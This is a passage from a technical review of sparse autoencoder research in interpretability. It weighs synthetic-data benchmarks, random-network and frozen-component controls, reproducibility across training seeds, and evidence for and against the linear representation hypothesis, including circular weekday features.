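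Even 0.88 is below the average F1 score of 0.974 that ordinary linear classifiers reached when trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information needed. Raising the L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also produce more false alarms.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, reconstructed best but scored poorly on both directions and detection, the opposite of Matryoshka. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, the other designs reconstructed less well, as expected. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, even though its latents matched the features less closely. This is probably because 25 well-chosen directions can approximate almost any vector in a small space, even if they don't match the true features. So although the amortisation theorem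 seems to imply that SAEs need a more powerful encoder, such an encoder can also make it easier to reconstruct activations from the wrong features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the representation hypothesis. Their data supports the first part, since it shows that SAEs would have trouble even if the hypothesis were true. A failure on a real network is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis. But the data cannot show that the hypothesis is true of real networks, where the SAEs might be flawed and the hypothesis might also be false.

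### An experiment with independent features

Korznikov and colleagues used simpler but more crowded data, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were independent, with no hierarchy, and 20 were active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

In the first version, all the features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

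Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This is surprising because the limit does not match the data. With independent features, the number active on one input varies, usually between about 11 and 29, and BatchTopK was designed for this variation. If the explanation is right, TopK's limit led training to a better dictionary even though it describes the data less accurately than BatchTopK's.

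In the second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. These percentages give equal weight to a feature that occurs on 6% of inputs and one that occurs on three in a million. If the recovered features were the most common ones, 7–9% of the features would account for 50–60% of all occurrences, and 43% for nearly 99%. The percentages therefore understate how well the three weaker designs did on typical inputs, but these designs would be little use for finding rare features.

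### Why did the two studies rank the variants differently?

The data sets differ in several ways that could affect the ranking:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
| Average number active | 20 | 34 |
| SAE width | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Relations between features | none | trees and correlations |
| Average similarity to the closest other feature | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
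| Best design | TopK | Matryoshka (TopK not tested) |

The figure of 0.36 comes from applying the SynthSAEBench formula for random directions to the other data set.

Matryoshka SAEs should do better when features are hierarchical. If all features are independent and equally common, none of them belongs in the smallest nested dictionary, whose few latents have to cover thousands of features and are likely to mix them. Matryoshka SAEs could also benefit from SynthSAEBench having four features for every latent. An SAE has to leave most of these features out, and the nested objective favors keeping the common, general ones. Correlation between features makes the number of active features vary more between inputs, which should put TopK at a disadvantage.

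How tightly the features are packed also matters. Under the rule from compressed sensing, recovery takes about 210 dimensions for SynthSAEBench, which has 768, and about 101 for the other data set, which has 100. The constant in the rule is unknown, but the second data set is much closer to the limit.

These explanations are reasonable, but they are not sufficient, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data and got much the same order as before:

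| Design | Variance explained, *k* = 20 | Match to true features, *k* = 20 | Match to true features, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

The match is the average similarity between features and their closest counterparts. Matryoshka SAEs came last here, although they came first in the original study, where they had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. In this table, by contrast, the designs that explain more variance at *k* = 20 also match the features better. All four designs improved at *k* = 100, far above the true L0 of 34, which fits the finding that an L0 that is too low does more harm than one that is too high.

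Training may explain much of the conflict. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for artificial data and gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss that revives dead latents separately in each nested dictionary. Their smallest nested dictionary had 128 latents, matching the number of trees in the data, which may have helped it learn the most general features. Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own experiment. The teams also scored matches differently, since only Chanin and Garriga-Alonso required each latent to pair with a different feature. To separate these causes, someone would have to test all the designs on both data sets and score them both ways.

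Until then, artificial data can't settle whether Matryoshka or TopK SAEs recover more features. Matryoshka's first place may not be the kind of unplanned success that Lakatos asked for, because its designers built it for hierarchies, the data contains hierarchies, and a second team did not get the same result. It looked unplanned because the design's main evidence had come from language models.

It is also unclear whether either ranking applies to a language model, because nobody knows how many features a model has or how they are related. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's lead to their simplified data, noting that on real activations, TopK SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored almost as well as fully trained ones. But they also argue that those scores don't show whether an SAE has found real features. If they are right, the scores cannot show that TopK's advantage disappears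 on a real model. TopK also kept its lead on the more realistic SynthSAEBench data.

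## Do trained autoencoders beat random controls, and do repeated runs agree?

Researchers can test whether an SAE recovers a real language model's true features without knowing what those features are. They can randomize something the SAE's scores should depend on and see whether the scores fall, or retrain the SAE and see whether the same latents return. Unlike a comparison of explained variance, either test could produce evidence against the recovery claim. The results so far are mostly unfavorable. SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well as normal ones on several benchmarks, and separate training runs often learn different dictionaries.

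### What a random control can show

Random controls for SAEs serve the same purpose as placebos in drug trials. If patients given a placebo recover as often as those given the drug, the recovery rate is no evidence that the drug works, though the drug may have an effect that recovery rates miss. Similarly, if a score stays high after a researcher removes what the SAE was supposed to learn, a high score can't show that an SAE has learned it.

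### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first released as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomized the rest. The third was the model before training.

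They also needed a condition in which an interpretability score should be low, so they took the trained model and gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred. The activations then no longer reflected the text.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether tokens in a set of passages were highlighted correctly. On the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise condition scored near chance. On the smallest models, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. On most measures of reconstruction, the trained and untrained models were also closer to each other than either was to the noise condition. Loss recovered was uninformative here because an untrained model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

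One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, *x = Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists their strengths. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* produces

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

This is a sparse sum with the same strengths along new directions. An SAE can find those directions, and its latents will respond to the same words as before. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues saw similar behavior in small random networks with ReLUs. These networks also seemed to make unstructured input sparser, so some of the structure may come from the network's design. Heap and colleagues left open which explanation matters more.

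If this is right, the interpretability score is accurate but measures less than people assumed. It measures whether a reader can describe when a latent is active, which does not require the network to have learned anything. For example, a latent in a random network that responds to "serendipitous" can be described accurately as doing so.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in untrained models, so most latents in the untrained models responded to one token or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen many single-token latents in an SAE trained on a model with shuffled weights, so this result somewhat supports their view that trained models have richer structure.

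The evidence for similar scores is also limited, because all the models were from the Pythia family. Automated scores had separated trained from random networks in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. In the board-game study by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a rare word is sparse in the text itself, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be sparse in the record of a game. They allow that SAEs may find more in trained models, and claim only that the usual average scores don't show it.

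### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary consists of random directions that never change, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
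- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. These are the averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | One-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
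| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88; guessing would score 0.5. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Trained SAEs usually beat the frozen baselines, though often by a small margin, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" them is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than a frozen version in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, even though a test with three seeds has little power.

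The frozen decoder's good probing score was to be expected, because the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. Chanin's audit of SAEBench showed that probing and interpretability scores do not depend on the decoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for these two scores, and it lowered both. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the test selects the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some random latents will correlate with the concept by chance.

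RAVEL scores do depend on the decoder. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because half of the score is for leaving other facts unchanged. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, only slightly above that baseline, while the trained SAE scored 0.72. But in the other two layers tested, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so those layers offer little basis for comparing them with controls.

### Can a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

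The soft-frozen SAE is the most troubling baseline because it scores closest to a normal SAE. Korznikov and colleagues designed it after noticing that one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 only 5% of the way through training, when most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. Its final explained variance was 0.86. They suspected that SAEs reconstruct activations mainly by combining nearly random directions efficiently. They also calculated that there is a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance that any latent starts close enough to a given feature to reach it.

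The obvious objection is that a latent can learn a great deal without reaching the feature exactly. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. At that limit, the latent's direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is the starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training can choose *u* freely. If it points *u* at a feature, the latent gets a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So the soft-frozen result shows that an SAE can get nearly normal scores with directions that are well off target, but it does not show that training contributed nothing.

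Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and RAVEL from 0.73 to 0.68. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a similarity of 0.31 is still far above chance. Only the frozen decoder prevents the dictionary from learning at all, and it lowered RAVEL to 0.55. RAVEL scores therefore depend on whether a dictionary has learned anything, but much less on how well it has learned. Such a measure is unlikely to reflect the smaller differences between most SAE variants.

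Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure. A wide margin over the baselines would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone.

### Do different seeds give the same latents?

Two SAEs can contain the same latents in a different order, so researchers have to match them before comparing runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched encoder directions and decoder directions separately, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Under their strict rule, a latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are above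 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same rule.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different latents. The SAEs tended to share a larger fraction of their latents when the language model was smaller and, for a given model, when the SAEs themselves were smaller.

The matching rule does not seem to cause the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) instead paired each latent with its nearest neighbor in the other dictionary, allowing repeats, and got almost the same matches. They also found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur from run to run. For example, one run might cover a four-dimensional subspace with four perpendicular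 directions, while another uses four that each have a similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with all of the first set. Under the strict rule these runs share no latents, even though their latents span the same subspace.

Two latents with high cosine similarity may not do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting the share of matched pairs in which removing either latent has the same effect on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, this share was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6.

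### Do dictionaries of different sizes agree?

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes by "stitching", or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of the added latents carry new information and improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so its dictionary must be incomplete. Others repeat what it already represents and are useful only as replacements for its own latents. For instance, latents for periods and commas could replace a general punctuation latent, while a base64 latent might add something new.

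Their meta-SAEs had shown that many latents, such as the one for Einstein, are compounds of simpler ones. If small dictionaries omit features and large ones contain compounds, no choice of width will produce a definitive list of basic features.

The evidence against large dictionaries is the weaker half of this argument. In the later comparison by Bussmann and colleagues, meta-SAEs did not explain nearly half of the variance in the directions of BatchTopK latents. A meta-SAE is also an SAE itself, so the parts it finds are no more certain to be the network's own features than the latents it divides.

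### Does more data bring runs together?

Perhaps runs disagree because they stop too early. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. These are the percentages of latents that passed the strict rule:

| Language model | ReLU, 5M | ReLU, 50M | BatchTopK, 5M | BatchTopK, 50M |
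|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 47% | 2% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 30% | 1% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | 24% | 32% | 2% | 15% |

Agreement rose with more training data in every case. Most benchmark scores showed no such steady trend, and reconstruction was almost as good with little data as with more. On Gemma, the share of loss recovered by SAEs trained on 5 million tokens was on average less than one percentage point below that of the reference SAEs. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing only 2% of their latents.

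Weakly matched latents can respond to different things. For the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma activations, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but few of those pairs were very similar. In one pair of ReLU latents with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

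The table isn't a fair basis for ranking ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs by reproducibility, although the ReLU SAEs score higher, because the two types weren't matched for sparsity. The ReLU SAEs had an L0 of about 100 to 1,400, depending on the model and the penalty, while the BatchTopK SAEs had targets of 80 or 160. The ranking also depends on how similar two latents must be to count as shared. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, 41% of ReLU latents and 49% of BatchTopK latents were shared on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens.

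The runs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, such as 2782 and 2782, which would almost never happen with separate random starts. If the starting weights were the same, a latent that barely moved during training would count as shared, and agreement between different seeds could be lower than the table suggests.

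### Which designs are most consistent?

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, compared designs using three seeds for each. They trained on two image models and two small language models, at three widths and three levels of sparsity. They measured the similarity of matched directions and the correlation between matched latents' activations on the same inputs.

No existing design did best on both measures of consistency between runs. Matching Pursuit SAEs learned the most similar directions, but their activations were much less consistent than those of ReLU and TopK SAEs. The 2024 encoders therefore have no clear advantage in consistency over the design they replaced.

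Choi and colleagues also proposed a method called ConSDL. It replaces the one-step encoder with classical sparse coding, because the team suspected that the encoder's inaccurate activations cause different runs to learn different dictionaries. To correct shrinkage, ConSDL recalculates the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty. It also penalizes similar directions that are active together.

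Averaged over all settings, ConSDL's matched directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for the average SAE design. The correlation of activations was 0.78, compared with about 0.57. Against the best SAE design on each measure, ConSDL's gains were 1.9% for cosine similarity and 13.3% for correlation. ConSDL takes more computation and did not do consistently better on sparse probing. Nobody has yet shown that its gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

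Duplicate latents can raise consistency scores, so the scores need to be checked for duplicates. Without its penalty on similar directions, ConSDL reached a similarity of 0.85 on the image model CLIP, but 5,564 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. The full method scored 0.78 with one duplicate. ReLU and Matching Pursuit SAEs also had many duplicates in some settings, so part of their agreement may come from duplicates.

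### What does disagreement count against?

Suppose a network has exactly as many features as an SAE has latents, and two equally good runs share 30% of their latents. If each run found a fraction *r* of the features, the two runs must share at least 2*r* − 1 of the features, so *r* can be at most 65%, and in this case disagreement is direct evidence of poor recovery.

But suppose the network has 100,000 features and each SAE has room for 30,000. If each run learns a random selection, two runs will share about 30% of their latents even though every latent is correct. Disagreement then rules out only the idea that a single run finds the one complete dictionary. The recurring subspaces are evidence that random selection doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because runs that had picked different features would be less likely to cover the same space.

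Agreement between runs is some evidence that they recovered the true features, but it isn't proof. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that designs whose directions were more consistent across runs also matched the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. But that figure combines easy and hard data sets, and easy data would raise both consistency and recovery. Runs can also agree on a mistake, because merging features that always occur together, such as "royal" and "male" in the earlier example, lowers the training loss in every run.

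Two methods can each be consistent across seeds and still learn different latents. On CLIP, a ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five similar ones for details such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in a glass. In the same model, a narrow ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, and a wide one had six for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Choi and colleagues present the extra latents as finer concepts, but the consistency scores don't show whether the network uses the general concept, the details or both.

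It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that SAEs recover some of a network's features, and that the latents that recur across runs are the best candidates. It is harder to say what the unstable latents indicate. If runs repeatedly find the same subspace but divide it differently, training may be missing the right directions, or that part of the network may have no preferred directions.

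## Are a network's activations really sparse sums of fixed directions?

If part of a network has no preferred directions, the representation claim is false for that part, and better training cannot lead an SAE to the right dictionary there. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models represent some concepts as single directions, but their activations probably contain other kinds of structure too. Researchers have tested the claim several times since 2024, mostly outside the papers that introduced new variants.

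### The weak form and the strong form

The idea that networks represent features as directions is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage et al. (2022) wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that it "isn't a trivial claim". *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two forms of it. The weak form is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many linear features doesn't show that a network contains nothing else.

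SAEs can be useful even if only the weak form is true, but the complete list of features that Cunningham and colleagues hoped for would need the strong form. It would also need every feature to make sense to a person, which Smith treated as a separate assumption. That assumption could fail if, for instance, a network used one direction to count how often it had repeated an internal step, because nobody could identify that feature by looking at the text that activates it.

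Smith's main argument against the strong form comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store explicitly. The chess program AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching through continuations. If it prefers one move because of a search 200 moves deep, some variable will store that preference, but there may be no variable that stores the reason for it. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so his example shows only that such knowledge is possible.

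Smith also described a regress. If a network recognizes Arabic by activating an Arabic feature, someone still has to explain what determines when the network activates that feature. In a later review of his essay, he thought this objection was probably fatal to any version of the strong form in which every feature has a clear meaning, and he wished he had chosen a more confident title.

Both arguments show that a list of features can't fully explain a network. They are less effective against the representation claim, which is only about activations. The knowledge Smith describes could be in the network's weights, while the activations at each layer are still sparse sums of directions. Refuting the claim requires finding activations with a different structure.

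### Single directions that change behavior

A classifier can detect a concept in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. Shi and colleagues therefore give their highest grades for evidence about features to studies that change a feature and measure the effect on behavior. Smith mentioned two well-known cases. One is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot in which researchers turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. The other is a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

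In a newer experiment, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026, *Spokes, not a Ring*) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and changed the activation at "Wednesday". Moving it along the direction that separates "early" from "late" made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it. Moving it equally far in a random direction changed the prediction by less than two minutes.

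Not every concept is this easy to control. A commenter on Smith's essay had helped test steering along single directions for many concepts and reported that it did not work well for many of them. The commenter took this as weak evidence that the network doesn't represent those concepts linearly. The evidence is weak because steering can also fail when a researcher has found the wrong direction or applied it at the wrong layer.

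### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They split the hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a line and that activations are sparse sums of features, and challenged only the first.

To tell a real multidimensional feature from several ordinary ones, they call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting it can separate it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds are parts that never occur together. A continuous circle doesn't separate in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0, so the two are not independent,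 and rotating the axes doesn't change this. Both coordinates are also nonzero at almost every point, so they are nearly always active together.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs a circle with few active latents is likely to learn many similar directions around it, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century formed circles in the correct order. These three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a combined measure of irreducibility.

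Next, they tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. They then replaced the position on the circle of the day named in the prompt with another day's, and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so two dimensions contained nearly all the information about the day that the model used.

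GPT-2 has circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a network can have a circle without being able to use it for this arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and they didn't know whether their search had missed them or few exist.

### A ring or seven spokes?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday on the circle than "very late on Monday" does, which suggested that the model represents time continuously. To check, Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth closed curve through the average positions of the seven days. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, they moved activations along the curve in equal steps and measured the effect later in the network. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

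Times of day shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In the train prompts, moving an activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. When prompts expressed doubt, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations moved toward the center along the line for one of the two days, rather than into the gap between them.

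This makes the weekday circle a weaker counterexample than it was in 2024. Seven states, each with its own direction and a variable strength, are close to what the representation claim predicts, and an SAE could represent them with seven latents. But the seven directions lie near one plane, and neighbors have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, whereas the superposition hypothesis predicts that features are almost at right angles. A dictionary of seven unrelated latents would also leave out the order of the days.

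It is unclear how much the model uses that order. Gupta and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. Days of the week are also discrete, so they may be unusually likely to form separate states. Gupta and colleagues left concepts that vary continuously, such as color, for later work.

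### Do SAEs capture curved features?

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B for temperature, age and color as well as for days. They modeled an activation as a sum of a few points, each from a different manifold (a smooth, low-dimensional shape, such as a curve or the surface of a sphere). If every manifold is a straight ray, this model is the same as the ordinary claim that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions.

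Take again a network that stores the hour of the day as a position on a circle. An SAE could represent it in three ways:

- **Capture:** the same small group of latents is active at every hour, and their strengths give the position.
- **Shattering:** each latent is active during one part of the day.
- **Dilution:** many latents with overlapping hours are active, and no small group is enough.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and using more led to dilution.

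They then trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step, and measured how well the group reconstructed the concept's shape. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, and they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

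This could explain why SAEs from different training runs differ, since two SAEs can divide the same circle at different points and reconstruct it equally well. It may also explain why Engels and colleagues found so few examples. When Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents, cosine similarity failed to separate the latents for colors, days and temperature. Measures of which latents are often or rarely active together worked better. The comparison used only three latents per concept, but the team's preferred method also found a group nobody had been looking for, related to imprecise measurements in scientific text.

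However, the study is better evidence about how SAEs treat curved shapes than about whether a network uses those shapes. Bhalla and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming real networks fit their model. They did find that moving an activation between the average positions of two concept values changes predictions smoothly. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues also saw smooth changes when they intervened near the output, but they saw steps when they intervened early in the network.

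To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues interpret these latents as pieces of a curve, but they also have a more conventional explanation. A year could be the sum of a decade direction and a digit direction, which is the structure that the representation claim describes.

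### The error that larger dictionaries leave behind

If activations are sparse sums of directions, a wide enough SAE should reconstruct them almost perfectly, provided it can use enough latents at once. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction error instead leveled off at about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents.

Simple curved features are unlikely to cause an SAE error that barely falls as the dictionary grows. Suppose an activation lies on a circle and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Twelve evenly spaced latents leave 2.3% of the variance unexplained, and 24 leave 0.6%. High-dimensional structure is much harder to cover. If the activation points in a random direction in 100 dimensions, the best of 1,000 randomly placed latents explains about 10% of it, and the best of a million explains about 20%. Such an error therefore suggests something spread over many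 dimensions, such as noise or many weak features that are active at once.

The error that remains when SAEs reconstruct a real model's activations could also come from the limit on active latents. If a token has 50 features and the SAE can use only 32 latents, it has to omit or merge some features. Training can also fail, as it did on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where every activation was a sparse sum by construction. The remaining error on real models shows that SAEs don't fully account for activations, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

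Common scores make this error look smaller than it is. Lucius Bushnaq points out in a forum post (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that a rise in a language model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, but most SAE papers plot the two as equal. An SAE could miss half, or even 90%, of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

### What each encoder assumes about a concept

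An encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each type of encoder can activate a latent only in regions of a certain shape. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent activates everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs work well for a concept only if such a boundary separates it from the others.

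Suppose a network stores temperature along one line, with "cold" at 1, "mild" at 2 and "hot" at 3. Any boundary that puts "mild" on the active side also puts "cold" or "hot" there, so a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can't have a latent that is active only for "mild". But the SAE can reconstruct all three points perfectly with one latent whose strength is 1, 2 or 3, and its explained variance and L0 would then look excellent. Hindupur and colleagues likewise conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity aren't enough to compare how well SAEs extract concepts.

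A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* strongest latents, so each latent tends to cover a wedge of directions. It works poorly when concepts differ more in strength than in direction. The fixed *k* is also a problem when concepts need different numbers of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters, and TopK had high error on concepts with more than *k* dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted somewhat better, but on other artificial data they were poor at detecting a concept that no flat boundary could separate. The team found the same limitations in a small model trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

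They also designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which each latent activates according to the input's distance from that latent's learned point. A latent whose point is at 2 could respond mainly to "mild". They don't expect one design to be best for all data, since each works only where its assumptions fit.

A flat boundary is a sensible choice if every concept has its own direction, so these failures matter only where that assumption is false. Comparing the 2024 designs with one another can hardly show where that is, because gated and BatchTopK SAEs, including the Matryoshka kind, normally work like JumpReLU SAEs after training and so share the assumption.

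### Is the sparsity in the data or in the network?

Even a sparse, readable and accurate dictionary may describe the input text better than it describes the network. For example, a network that draws animals on request might use 50 numbers in its later layers, such as size, furriness and tail length, with every drawing using all 50. Each request names one animal, so an SAE trained on these layers could reconstruct the activations with one latent for giraffes, another for elephants and so on. The latents would be easy to interpret, but the layers themselves would have no separate variable for "giraffe".

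Steering can't show whether the list of animals or the 50 numbers better describes the network's computation. Turning on the giraffe latent would make the network draw a giraffe in either case, because the latent's direction sets all 50 numbers to suitable values. A better test is to change tail length alone, or to choose values for an animal that never appeared in training, such as a unicorn. If the network draws a sensible unicorn, the 50 numbers are the better description.

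A forum post, *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, gives a smaller example. In it, a layer's effect on the output across twenty inputs depends mostly on two properties, redness and cubeness, which seem like the layer's natural features. An SAE with twenty latents could instead assign one latent to each input and reconstruct every activation with a single active latent.

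One reply is that a language model does many different jobs, and any one passage involves only a few. When drawing an animal, the model may use all its variables for that job at once, but it doesn't use them when writing code. Those variables are therefore sparse over the whole training text, even if they are dense within one job. This is a good reason to expect sparsity, but it doesn't show that an SAE will divide up each job the way the network does.

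A limited dictionary may help an SAE learn a network's separate features instead of their combinations. Smith considered a network that represents three colors and three shapes separately. An SAE needs six latents to match this, but nine to give each colored shape its own latent. Using six leaves three latents for other features, which matters when the dictionary is too small to cover them all. The limit on active latents favors the nine combined latents, though, because a red circle then activates one latent instead of two. Which effect is stronger depends on the width of the dictionary and how often each combination occurs.

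Another reply is that a language model learns regularities in text, so it should have learned much of the structure in the data. This is plausible, but SAEs trained on random transformers get similar interpretability scores, so readable latents alone aren't evidence of it. Interventions that separate the two explanations, like the unicorn test, would be better evidence.

### Was the premise never tested?

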